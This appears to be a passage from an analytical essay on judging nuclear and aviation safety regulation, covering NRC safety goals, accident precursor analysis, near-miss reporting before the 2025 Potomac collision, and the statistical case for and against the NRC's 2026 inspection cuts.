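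The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted to use the goals to evaluate the regulations, not to make decisions about particular plants. In 1987 it proposed that the NRC estimate the risk at a sample of plants and see whether reactors built and run under its rules met the goals as a class. The commissioners supported this, and in 1990 they declined to make the numbers a licensing requirement because the estimates were too uncertain. They also reported that a sample of plants had done better than the health objectives required, which they said "may or may not" mean the regulations were too strict.

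Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, told the NRC's commissioners that the safety goal policy was not a regulation but had influenced the guidelines for deciding when existing plants must upgrade. To require an upgrade that goes beyond the legal standard of adequate protection, the NRC must show that it would make the plant substantially safer and that the benefit would justify the cost. The staff usually judge whether the safety gain is substantial by estimating how much the upgrade would reduce the modelled risk.

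### Targets in other countries

French regulators have been more reluctant to rely on numerical risk estimates. ASN's basic safety rule of December 2002, *Développement et utilisation des études probabilistes de sûreté*, bases reactor safety mainly on deterministic analysis, in which the designer shows that the plant can withstand a fixed list of accidents with a margin. EDF must also prepare a risk assessment for each type of reactor and summarise it at each periodic safety review. Under the rule, any numerical objectives are guides rather than strict limits. In its 2022 annual report, ASN still treated risk models as a complement to deterministic studies, not a substitute.

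The assessment required under the 2002 rule covered one reactor at a time. EDF did not have to include fires, floods or earthquakes, although the rule allowed for adding some of these later. The assessment would not have covered an accident like Fukushima, where a tsunami disabled several reactors at once.

France does have a numerical objective for its newer design, the EPR. Overall core damage frequency should be below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, counting all types of event and allowing for uncertainty. *PCSR* (2012), a safety report that the utility EDF and the reactor's builder AREVA submitted to British regulators, takes this objective from guidelines that French and German authorities developed.

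Britain sets two levels for each risk, a basic safety level that a plant should at least meet and a stricter objective. In the 2006 edition of the regulator's principles, which EDF and AREVA used, accidents that would give someone off the site a dose above 1,000 millisieverts have a basic level of 1 in 10,000 a year and an objective of 1 in a million. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, the figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. EDF and AREVA treated the basic levels as limits. But according to *The new safety assessment principles*, a summary by the consultancy Risktec, an operator may exceed them if it has an extremely strong argument that reducing the risk further is not reasonably practicable. A new edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), is out for consultation.

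Finland limits annual radiation doses and releases of caesium-137, and has design objectives for the frequency of core damage and large releases. Japan has a goal of one in a million for the risk of death, whether prompt or from cancer, and also has goals for core damage and containment failure.

An evaluator can't rank these countries by how strict their numbers are, because the numbers cover different things. The EPR's second objective for core damage, 1 in a million per reactor-year, is ten times as strict as the first but excludes fires, floods and other hazards. EDF and AREVA also left sabotage out of their assessment altogether.

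### A billion hours between failures

Aircraft regulators ask for even smaller probabilities. The FAA requires each safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion flight-hours between failures. Downer points out that a single test rig would have to run for more than 114,000 years without a failure to demonstrate this. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would take three times as long, so even a thousand rigs running at once would need more than 300 years.

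Manufacturers avoid having to test a system for a billion hours by multiplying the failure probabilities of its independent units, as reactor engineers do. If two independent units each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. One test rig can run for 32,000 hours in less than four years.

Downer argues that neither the tests nor the multiplication can justify such a small number. Engineers must choose which features of real flight a test should reproduce, and they can never be sure they have thought of everything that matters. When the FAA tests whether an engine can survive hitting birds, it fires freshly killed birds into the engine from a cannon, because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still disagree about what type of bird to use, how many to fire and how fast.

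Small doubts about a reliability calculation matter when the claim is one failure in a billion hours, though they don't for most products. Suppose engineers calculate that a system will fail once in a billion hours, but there is one chance in a thousand that they have missed something and it will really fail once in 100,000 hours. That doubt alone adds one expected failure per 100 million hours, ten times the calculated rate.

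Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses the term "epistemic accident" for an accident caused by a mistaken belief that engineers had good reason to hold. He gives the example of the Boeing 737. Boeing had divided the plane's skin into small panels, edged with straps that were supposed to stop a tear from spreading. In April 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage in flight. Investigators blamed corrosion and metal fatigue.

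### Why predictions work for airliners and not for reactors

Airliners have turned out to be about as reliable as the FAA predicted, although if Downer is right about tests and models, its predictions should often be badly wrong. Downer's explanation is that in practice the FAA bases its predictions on how earlier aircraft have performed, not on tests and models. It checks that the changes in a new aircraft won't make it less reliable, then assumes that it will be about as reliable as the earlier ones.

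This works because airliner designs change very little. Manufacturers put composite materials and electronic flight controls in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Airlines also fly so much that rare faults show up, and investigators examine the causes thoroughly. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators traced the cause to stress at the corners of the rectangular windows, which pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such lessons are often specific to a design, so they stay useful only while the design stays much the same.

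Reactors are too few and too varied in design to provide the same evidence. Downer calculates that even if the roughly 400 reactors operating before Fukushima had all run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would have accumulated only about a tenth of the experience needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. The NRC therefore has to rely on tests and models, whereas the FAA only appears to rely on them. Downer concludes that reactors are probably less safe than their assessments suggest, and that governments should plan for severe accidents instead of dismissing them as too unlikely.

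After Chernobyl and Fukushima, many nuclear experts argued that those reactors were too different from others for the accidents to provide much evidence about safety elsewhere. Downer replies that, if so, a reactor's accident-free years are equally weak evidence about the safety of reactors that differ from it.

Downer's main argument is convincing, but parts of it go too far. By Downer's count, the Boeing 737 made 232 million flights between 1976 and 2003. Even at two hours each, those flights total less than half a billion hours, which is enough to show that the aircraft as a whole is very reliable but not to confirm a billion-hour claim for any single system. It is also hard to say how much a design can change and still count as stable. Downer treats composite materials as a cautious step, while acknowledging that many aviation engineers consider them a radical one. Concorde, Downer's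 example of an airliner that broke with the standard design, made too few flights to settle the matter.

French standardisation would make reactors more like airliners, but a series of similar reactors would still have too short an operating record to establish a very low core damage frequency. If all 32 of EDF's 900-megawatt reactors ran for 40 years without core damage, they would accumulate 1,280 reactor-years, and the upper bound on their core damage frequency would still be about 1 in 430 per reactor-year.

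In a later book, Downer (2024), in *Rational Accidents*, argued that aviation's methods are much harder to transfer to other technologies than people assume.

### Using models to rank weaknesses

Risk analysts reasonably reply to much of this that a model can be useful even if nobody believes its estimate of total risk. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee acknowledged that analysts cannot calculate risk precisely, because data are variable, some physical processes are poorly understood and no analysis is complete. It still thought the NRC and the industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with risk models than without them.

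The history of station blackouts supports the committee, because a risk study's finding about them was useful whether or not its estimate of total risk was right. According to the NRC's *Item 44 Station Blackout*, the 1975 study estimated that the total risk from nuclear accidents was low but found that blackouts could be an important part of it at one of the two plants it examined. This finding, together with operators' trouble with diesel generators, led the NRC to make blackouts a priority in 1979 and to issue a rule on them in June 1988.

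Designers use models in the same way. EDF and AREVA used their risk assessment to revise the EPR's design and to compare the EPR with existing reactors. They also aimed for a balanced design, in which no single class of accident would contribute more than about a tenth of the risk.

Rankings are more robust than totals because an error that affects every option equally cancels out, but an error that affects some options more than others can change the ranking. In the blackout example, the plant could add a third generator, or it could speed up repairs to halve the chance that power comes back too late. Faster repairs cut the risk by 50%. A third generator cuts it by 95% if the generators fail independently, but by only 28% when the model includes shared causes of failure. An analyst who left out the shared causes would therefore recommend the wrong improvement.

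### Judging a regime by its modelled risk

The blackout rule is also one of the few regulations that a regulator has evaluated using modelled risk. Raughley, of the NRC's research office, compared the agency's expectations with the outcomes for plants' ability to cope with a blackout, generator reliability, risk reduction, and costs and benefits. The NRC's reviewers concluded that the average reduction in core damage frequency was consistent with the agency's objective of 2.6 in 100,000 per reactor-year. In a fleet of 94 reactors, that would prevent about one core damage accident every 400 years, so nobody could have detected the benefit by counting accidents.

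Part of this reduction rests on evidence that people can check. In a later assessment of 103 plants, the NRC found that the risk from blackouts and other losses of grid power was lower than in earlier estimates, partly because diesel generators were working better. Plants test their generators often, so the failure rates are measured rather than assumed. It is harder to show that the rule caused the improvement. The rule applied to every plant, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and operators might have improved their generators anyway.

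Modelled risk can also fall when nothing at the plant has changed. An analyst may replace a cautious assumption with a more realistic one, as the French rule recommends, or leave out a hazard that an earlier study included. A fair comparison uses the same model and the same list of hazards for the old plant and the new one. The evaluator can then see how much of the fall comes from new equipment or better failure records, and how much from the analyst's judgement.

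Even a careful comparison may miss how well people run the plant, which is the part of safety that a regulator influences most. In 1987 the advisory committee wanted a separate objective for operation, because the methods of the time dealt mainly with system design. The commissioners agreed in 1990 that good operation was vital, but said they could not quantify it in the same way. Lax oversight could become a shared cause of failure by letting maintenance deteriorate throughout a plant, making many systems less reliable at once. The modelled risk might not rise until the resulting faults appeared in the records.

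## Near misses and precursors

Evaluators can also study faults that actually happened. When a generator at a nuclear plant fails a test, or two aircraft pass too close, nobody is hurt, but at least one safeguard has failed, and an analyst can assess how much protection was left. The NRC has done this for reactors since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates the probability of core damage from each serious fault. A committee reviewing the first large risk study had recommended this approach in 1978, and the Three Mile Island accident made it urgent.

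### From event report to probability

American law requires nuclear companies to report any failure of a safety function and any departure from their licence conditions. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison 2004), they almost always comply, because the NRC's resident inspectors would notice an omission and the penalties are severe.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the agency screens and analyzes these reports. Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, read each one and keep those that meet any of several criteria, such as a loss of grid power, an emergency shutdown with complications or the failure of an important safety system. This removes about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst then drops events in which the equipment could still have done its job, or was out of service for less time than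 the plant's rules allow. For the rest, the analyst adjusts the NRC's risk model of the plant to match what happened, and checks whether other equipment was out of service at the same time. A second analyst and a manager review the work, and the company has 30 days to comment on any event that counts as a precursor.

If equipment was broken but nothing else happened, the analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability over the time it was broken. The invented reactor used earlier to explain station blackouts loses grid power once in 25 years, has two diesel generators that each fail 5% of the time, and suffers core damage in 15% of blackouts. Suppose a test reveals that one generator has been broken for three months. The chance of losing the grid in three months is 1%, so the chance of core damage in that period was 1% × 5% × 15%, or 7.5 in 100,000. Had neither generator been broken,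 it would have been 1% × 0.25% × 15%, or about 0.4 in 100,000. The increase is about 7 in 100,000.

If the reactor shut down unexpectedly or lost grid power, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability instead. Suppose the grid fails at the same reactor, one generator doesn't start and the other works. The analyst treats the grid failure and the broken generator as certain, but gives the working generator its usual 5% chance of failing. The result is 5% × 15%, or 0.75%. The probability can be much lower at real plants than in this invented example. When a reactor at South Texas lost grid power in July 2024, the NRC put it at 4 in a million.

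A broken piece of equipment counts as a precursor if it added at least one in a million to the probability of core damage. For shutdowns and losses of power, the threshold is one in a million or the probability of core damage from a routine but serious fault at the same plant, a lasting loss of its normal cooling, whichever is higher. Oddly, this rule excluded a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 but included the less dangerous event at South Texas. The fire had a 6 in a million probability of core damage, which was below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million.

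The NRC calls a precursor "important" if the probability of core damage was at least 1 in 10,000, and "significant" if it was at least 1 in 1,000. The latest significant precursor was in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had cracked nozzles, a damaged reactor vessel head and possible faults in its emergency cooling. The NRC put the probability of core damage there at 6 in 1,000.

### Ten precursors in 2024

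Companies filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). The first screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. Eight of these reports led to nine precursors, because one faulty generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania counted once for each of the plant's two reactors. The tenth precursor, a generator failure at Waterford, came from an inspection finding, and the company had not filed an event report about it.

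Six of the ten involved faults in diesel generators or the equipment that supports them. There were 16 such precursors in the three years to 2024, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history, set in 1990–1992. This increase deserves attention because more reliable generators had been part of the evidence that the blackout rule worked, although the ten-year trend in generator precursors was not statistically significant.

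From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme. Two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

### How large a rise the NRC could have missed

Hunter found no trend in the overall rate of precursors (p = 0.6). If the true rate had been constant, a trend at least as strong as the one observed would have appeared by chance about 60% of the time. A rising rate might also have produced these results, so the NRC's conclusion that its oversight remains effective depends on how large a rise Hunter could have detected with these data.

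The coin-toss formula for comparing two regimes also works for two halves of a decade. Suppose that the expected number of precursors was 37 in the first five years, half of the actual total. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise, the expected number in the next five would have to be about 65, or 76% higher. The second half would then have 63.7% of all precursors, and the number needed is

N = [(1.96 × ½ + 0.84 × √(0.637 × 0.363)) ÷ (0.637 − ½)]² ≈ 102,

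which is 37 plus 65. A rise of 50% would have about an even chance of escaping notice, and a rise of 25% would escape about five times in six.

A test that uses each year's count, as the NRC's does, is only slightly better at detecting a steady trend. For the test to detect it, the rate would have to grow by about 12% a year, from roughly 4 precursors in the first year to 12 in the last. Both calculations assume that precursors happen independently. The Susquehanna generator shows that they sometimes cluster, which makes a real trend harder to detect.

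The most dangerous events provide even less information. Hunter also reported no trend in important precursors, but only two occurred in a decade. That count is compatible with a true average anywhere from about one every 40 years to seven every ten years. The NRC's index of total risk weights each precursor by its probability, and it has the same weakness because those two events dominate it.

The NRC tested nine overlapping groups of precursors for trends. Only one trend, a decline at boiling-water reactors, reached the NRC's threshold, with a p-value of 0.05. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result more than a third of the time.

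The flat trend is therefore good evidence that the rate of precursors did not triple over the decade, but only weak evidence that it did not rise by a third. A gradual weakening of inspections might cause a moderate decline in plant safety, which could easily have gone unnoticed.

### The fall since the 1980s

For the first precursor study, analysts read about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. In effect, they counted an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage as a thousandth of an accident, added up the fractions and divided by the number of reactor-years. They estimated a severe core damage frequency of about 1 in 430 per reactor-year. The NRC gave a range of 1 in 590 to 1 in 220, including the contribution of three major events. The estimate of 1 in 430 was about eight times the upper bound in the 1975 risk study, which had relied on models without this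 check against operating experience.

For 1980 and 1981, the estimate fell to about 1 in 6,250. Sattison attributes this to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer faults that affected several systems at once. Precursors were at least as frequent as before but less serious, so a count alone would not have shown the improvement.

Analysts first applied the one-in-a-million threshold to the events of 1987. They found 33 precursors for that year and 27 to 32 for each of the next five. The number then fell to 16 in 1993 and 9 in 1994, and averaged 7.4 a year from 2015 to 2024, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

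But the methods had also changed. In the analyses for 1992 and 1993, the NRC began crediting plants for backup equipment and procedures that the earlier models had left out. It introduced more detailed models for the 1994 events. Either revision could lower the modelled probability of an event without any change at the plant. Sattison, who worked on the programme's models, wrote that it "would not be appropriate" to read overall risk trends from the reports.

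More recent changes may have had the opposite effect. Analysts added earthquakes to the assessment of broken equipment in 2018, and high winds in 2020. Counting more hazards can raise a fault's estimated risk above the threshold, so a flat count might hide some improvement. To remove this problem, the NRC would have to run old events through today's models, or today's events through old ones.

### Who finds the faults

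Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings, as did 51% of those in the past decade. The NRC therefore judges its oversight partly by faults that its own inspectors found and graded. If inspectors looked less carefully, they would probably find fewer precursors, and the record would look better.

The count leaves out some faults. Companies don't usually have to report the failure of one unit in a system that has several. Analysts look back no more than a year for other equipment that was broken at the same time, and most plant models still leave out internal fires and floods. Analysts can estimate some of these risks in other ways, but less precisely.

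The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has provided another check from outside. Its *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* explains to the public how the NRC selects events. During the 2010s the group also published yearly reviews of near misses, based on events that had led the NRC to send a special inspection team. The reviews described how the company had let each event happen and how well the NRC had responded. They could challenge the NRC's judgement of an event, but they relied on its inspection reports and so couldn't find events it had overlooked.

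### Reporting and flight data in aviation

Airlines and aviation regulators record many more near misses than nuclear regulators do. American air traffic controllers must report certain events, such as aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow. Pilots and controllers can also report mistakes and hazards voluntarily, through schemes that remove their names and do not punish them. NASA runs one of these schemes for the FAA and publishes reports going back to 1988.

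In flight-data monitoring, airlines download data from aircraft recorders and look for signs of trouble, such as a warning from the collision-avoidance system. This doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. An FAA programme combines the recorder data with voluntary reports from many companies. It had 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 by 2024, including 45 airlines.

Someone still has to decide which events matter. Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* (2014) is a study of how five airlines and two safety agencies in Britain and Australia do this. In a review for the LSE, John Downer gives two examples of how much near misses differ. In 1989, a Boeing 747 approaching Heathrow in fog cleared a hotel by a few feet, and the danger was obvious. A controller who almost confuses two flights' call signs may come just as close to disaster without noticing or leaving any record.

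Macrae found that investigators use rules of thumb as well as formal procedures to decide whether a small irregularity points to a larger risk. What counts as a near miss therefore depends partly on the investigator's judgement, and two competent teams could count different numbers of them in the same flights. Macrae's fieldwork shows how airlines learn from such events, but it can't establish how many crashes that learning prevented.

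### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, an official path along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to one of the runways. Even a helicopter flying over the east bank at the 200-foot height limit would have passed only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach.

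The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, examined what the authorities could have known beforehand. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives these counts of close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport:

| Source | Period | Encounters | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 2020–2024 | 85 | 18 |
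| Controllers' mandatory reports | 2013–2024 | 90 | 8 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 26 | 2 |
| NASA's reporting scheme | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Radar: within 500 feet, on Routes 1 and 4 | 2018–2025 | 348 | 67 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 15,214 | 4,700 |

Several of the reports described the problems that contributed to the collision, including helicopters flying above their height limit and one controller doing two jobs. Yet the airline, the pilots' and controllers' unions and the FAA's air traffic organisation had not identified a heightened risk of collision from their data.

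One reassuring comparison with other airports left out the part of the approach where the collision happened. The collision-avoidance system on airliners had ordered pilots to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, against a national average of 21.7. But the system doesn't give these orders below about 900 feet, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The FAA also had an automated system that used radar to flag risky encounters. It flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. NTSB chair Homendy (2026), presenting the agency's analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, attributes this partly to reviewers looking mostly for broken rules rather than danger. Controllers often let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight, so two aircraft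 could pass very close without anyone breaking a rule.

These warnings were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight. Of the 16,116 voluntary reports pilots had filed about the airport, 85 concerned helicopters, or about half of one per cent. The radar counts include many encounters in which the pilots could see each other and were in little danger. The FAA's system ranked encounters by risk but did not estimate the probability of a collision, whereas the NRC's models do estimate the probability of core damage. There was also no standard definition of "too close", so nobody could readily say whether Washington was worse than other busy airports.

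The FAA's response to its own controllers is harder to excuse. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why managers had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark the danger areas on pilots' charts, but the FAA refused because its charting rules used the term "hotspot" only for places on the ground. The FAA could not produce records of the yearly route reviews that its rules required.

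FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the placement of the route, the failure to review routes and available data, and the "failure to act on recommendations". An evaluator could have discovered much of this before the accident by choosing a few serious warnings and following what happened to each. This would show whether a regime corrects the dangers its own staff have found. It requires no statistical power, but it would not give an accident rate. The same exercise would suit the NRC's generator precursors.

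### More danger or more candour

The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report. If reports double, flying may have become more dangerous or pilots may have become more candid, and an evaluator can't tell which from the total alone.

The Army's record at Washington is an extreme case of missing reports. Military flights made up 79% of the helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the collision, but the Army had no near-miss reports from the area and did not monitor flight data from its helicopters. The NTSB found that 49% of helicopter flights on the section of Route 4 near the collision had exceeded the height limit at least once, so the lack of Army reports is better evidence of poor reporting than of safety. Army crews may not have had most of the close encounters, however. When analysts could identify the helicopter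 that had set off an airliner's collision warning, it nearly always belonged to a police or medical operator, although in many cases they could not identify the other aircraft.

People may also not report problems because they fear the consequences. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reported that staff in the FAA's air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues. If the FAA reduces that fear, voluntary reports should increase, and anyone who uses the number of reports to measure danger would conclude that safety had got worse.

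When reports increase, an evaluator can look at how serious the reported events are to help judge whether people have become more candid or danger has increased. Greater candor should mostly add reports of minor events, because serious ones were already harder to hide. If danger has increased, serious events should become more common too. This test needs enough serious events to reveal a change, and American reactors had only two important precursors in ten years.

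A better check is to compare the reports with a record that doesn't depend on the people involved. If pilots file more reports but radar shows no more close encounters than before, they have probably become more candid, whereas a rise in both probably means the danger has increased. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, with their locations. Evaluators could then compare airports and years by the same measure, but would still need pilots' and controllers' accounts to learn why the aircraft came so close.

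## Inspection findings and performance indicators

NRC inspectors find many of the faults that become precursors, but most of the problems they record are much less serious. Since April 2000, the agency has used the Reactor Oversight Process to grade these problems and combine them with figures that the companies report. King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, writes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that critics considered the previous system inconsistent and highly subjective.

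### How the NRC grades a reactor

The system covers seven areas of safety, which the NRC calls cornerstones: events that could start an accident, systems that would stop it, barriers that hold radioactive material in, emergency planning, workers' radiation doses, the public's radiation doses, and security.

GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, describes the grading. Every quarter the companies report 17 performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns over the past year. Every plant, however well it performs, also receives at least the baseline inspections, in which inspectors check samples of equipment, maintenance and paperwork and verify the companies' figures.

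When inspectors find a problem, they ask whether the company failed to meet a requirement or standard and could have foreseen and prevented the failure. If so, and if they judge the problem "more than minor", it becomes an inspection finding. NRC staff then grade it green, white, yellow or red, usually by how much it raised the risk of core damage or a release of radiation. Similar faults can get different colours. For example, two plants had similar faults in their backup cooling pumps, but the NRC graded one green and the other white because the faults affected the plants' safety differently.

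The indicators use the same four colours. A table called the action matrix converts all the colours into one of five categories for each reactor. These were the rules when GAO described them, with the categories' current names:

| Category | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Licensee response | Everything green | Baseline inspections only |
| Regulatory response | One white result, or two in different cornerstones | Checks that the company has fixed the problem and its causes |
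| Degraded cornerstone | Two white results in one cornerstone, any three white results, or one yellow | Looks for wider problems of the same kind |
| Degraded performance | Several yellow results, one red, or a cornerstone degraded for five quarters | Sends a team, sometimes for months, to examine whether the reactor can keep running |
| Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can protect the public | Orders the company to change or stop its operations |

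The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in the top category for 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). The other five, all in the second category, were Hope Creek in New Jersey, VC Summer in South Carolina, one reactor at South Texas and two at Watts Bar in Tennessee.

Having 95% of reactors in one category is a good result, but it doesn't help an evaluator tell those reactors apart. The inspections behind the result were also incomplete. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that the NRC rated itself red on completion of the year's baseline inspections because a government shutdown had interrupted them.

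### Differences among inspectors

The NRC divides its inspectors among four regional offices. GAO compared the findings they made from 2000 to 2012, separating low-level findings (green findings and similarly minor violations) from more serious ones.

| Region | Reactors | Inspection hours per reactor | Low-level findings per reactor | Low-level findings per 1,000 hours | Serious findings per reactor |
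|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 26 | 21,600 | 96.8 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Southeast | 33 | 16,100 | 57.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Midwest | 24 | 21,100 | 131.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| West | 21 | 18,900 | 153.6 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

Reactors in the West had 2.7 times as many low-level findings as those in the Southeast. GAO reported a more than 3.5-fold gap after adjusting for inspection hours, but its calculation divided by the number of reactors twice. The West had 2.3 times as many findings per inspection hour.

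NRC officials suggested several innocent explanations for the regional difference, and GAO checked those it could. Age did not fit the pattern, since the West's reactors were on average five years younger than the Southeast's. Neither did time under extra inspection, which averaged about 11 quarters per reactor in both regions. Ownership fitted better. In the Southeast, 94% of reactors belonged to companies with several plants, which can share staff and lessons, compared with 24% in the West. GAO could not check the quality of maintenance because it had no data on it.

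Some NRC officials, including inspectors in the West, told GAO that the western office pursued small problems more aggressively. Managers also interpreted "more than minor" differently and could combine several problems into one finding or record each separately.

The serious findings offer a rough check, because NRC headquarters helps review them. If the West's plants had been 2.7 times as bad, they should have had many more serious findings too. Their rate of serious findings was only 13% higher than the Southeast's, and allowing for chance, the true ratio was probably between 0.8 and 1.7. Much of the difference in low-level findings therefore probably came from the inspectors. The West's inspectors may also have prevented serious problems by catching small ones early, in which case a high count would be a sign of good oversight.

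An evaluator who used green findings to compare a plant in Arizona with one in Georgia would therefore be partly comparing two NRC offices. Comparing plants within one region removes that difference but not the differences among individual inspectors. Since the NRC moves its resident inspectors to other plants every seven years, an evaluator could estimate an inspector's influence by checking whether the number of findings at a plant changes abruptly when its inspector does.

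Comparisons over time have the same weakness. After GAO's review, the NRC trained its inspectors to apply the threshold more consistently. King names this training as one of many reasons the number of green findings began to fall in 2015, so some of the fall reflects a change in what inspectors recorded.

### The 2026 cut in inspections

In 2024 Congress told the NRC to look for improvements in its inspection programme, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to remove unnecessary burdens from the Reactor Oversight Process. King's proposal of February 2026 would reduce baseline inspection at a typical two-reactor site from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, a cut of 38%. These are hours of direct inspection only, so they are far fewer than the 5,960 hours per reactor that the NRC reports for all inspection and assessment. Hours would fall by 56% for emergency planning, 48% for security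 and 30% for reactor safety.

King justified the cut mainly by four trends:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Precursors | About 60% fewer a year than in 2000 |
| Unplanned shutdowns | Since 2020, about half the yearly average of the system's first five years |
| Findings graded white or worse | Yearly average about 70% lower since 2015 than in 2000–2014 |
| Indicators graded white or worse | Yearly average 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014 |

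Required baseline inspection hours had fallen by only 7% since 2000. King concluded that safety had improved faster than inspection hours had fallen, and that the NRC could inspect less without weakening its oversight. Weaver agreed in *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, adding that equipment installed after Fukushima had helped lower the fleet's risk.

King's staff also counted how many findings each type of inspection produced per hour, and proposed cutting some of the types that produced few. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended this in a video for staff, saying that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning found little because the companies now managed these programmes well (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has...*, CNN).

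The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March with two changes, which are set out in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026). King had wanted to abolish a team inspection of how well companies find and correct their own problems. The commissioners kept it, but with a smaller team and only once every three years. King had also wanted to replace the existing engineering inspections, which averaged 280 hours a year, with a single 175-hour inspection every year. The commissioners decided to hold that inspection only every three years too, which averages about 58 hours a year.

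The surviving team inspection adds back about 35 hours a year, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. If the rest of King's plan stayed the same, the two changes bring the total to about 1,160 hours, a 42% cut. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still lists the cut as 38%.

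### Objections and replies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from commissioners who voted for most of the plan. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell called King's account of nearly constant inspection hours somewhat misleading, because the hours had risen to about 2,400 a year in 2007–2012 before falling. This correction may slightly strengthen King's case, since serious findings stayed low as the hours fell. But Power Magazine attributes an earlier increase mainly to security orders after the attacks of September 2001, and hours spent inspecting guards and fences would have had little effect on pumps and generators.

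Crowell also objected to King's reason for abolishing the team inspection, which was that none of the white findings from the previous ten years had come from it. The inspection is meant to check whether a company's system for correcting faults works, so that small faults don't become white findings. In *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) made a similar point about engineering inspections. Inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, so most of their findings are green, and the value of their work appears only when the equipment is needed in an emergency.

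King acknowledged in a list of drawbacks that inspectors might miss some hidden faults and take longer to notice a plant in decline. The NRC replied mainly that other safeguards would remain, and its *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* lists four, including the resident inspectors at every site and a yearly engineering inspection. The commissioners then removed the engineering inspection, although Crowell had asked for no further reduction in its frequency until the NRC had reviewed how well the new version worked.

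Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told CNN that Trump's orders had broken the NRC's independence. Former commissioner Stephen Burns was less alarmed. He said a reduction wasn't bad in itself, but the NRC needed to evaluate it. An NRC spokesman replied to critics that inspections had averaged more than 1,900 hours a year since 2018 while safety had steadily improved, and that the agency could adjust the hours later.

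### Why the trends don't justify the cut

The spokesman's figures describe how plants performed with more than 1,900 hours of inspection a year, so they don't show how plants would perform with 1,200. The plants may have become safer for other reasons and need less inspection, or inspection may be one of the things keeping them safe, and all four of King's trends are consistent with either explanation.

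The required hours had changed so little that the record also contains almost no information about the effect of changing them. King conceded that the exact number of hours needed could not be determined from the trends. The precursor rate is also weaker support than it looks, because it has shown no clear trend since 2015.

Weaver's remark about equipment suggests a better argument for the cut. If new backup equipment has made each fault less dangerous, an hour spent looking for faults prevents less harm than it used to, and at some point it is no longer worth its cost. This argument doesn't depend on falling counts of findings, but it requires an estimate of how much risk an hour of inspection removes, which King's paper does not provide.

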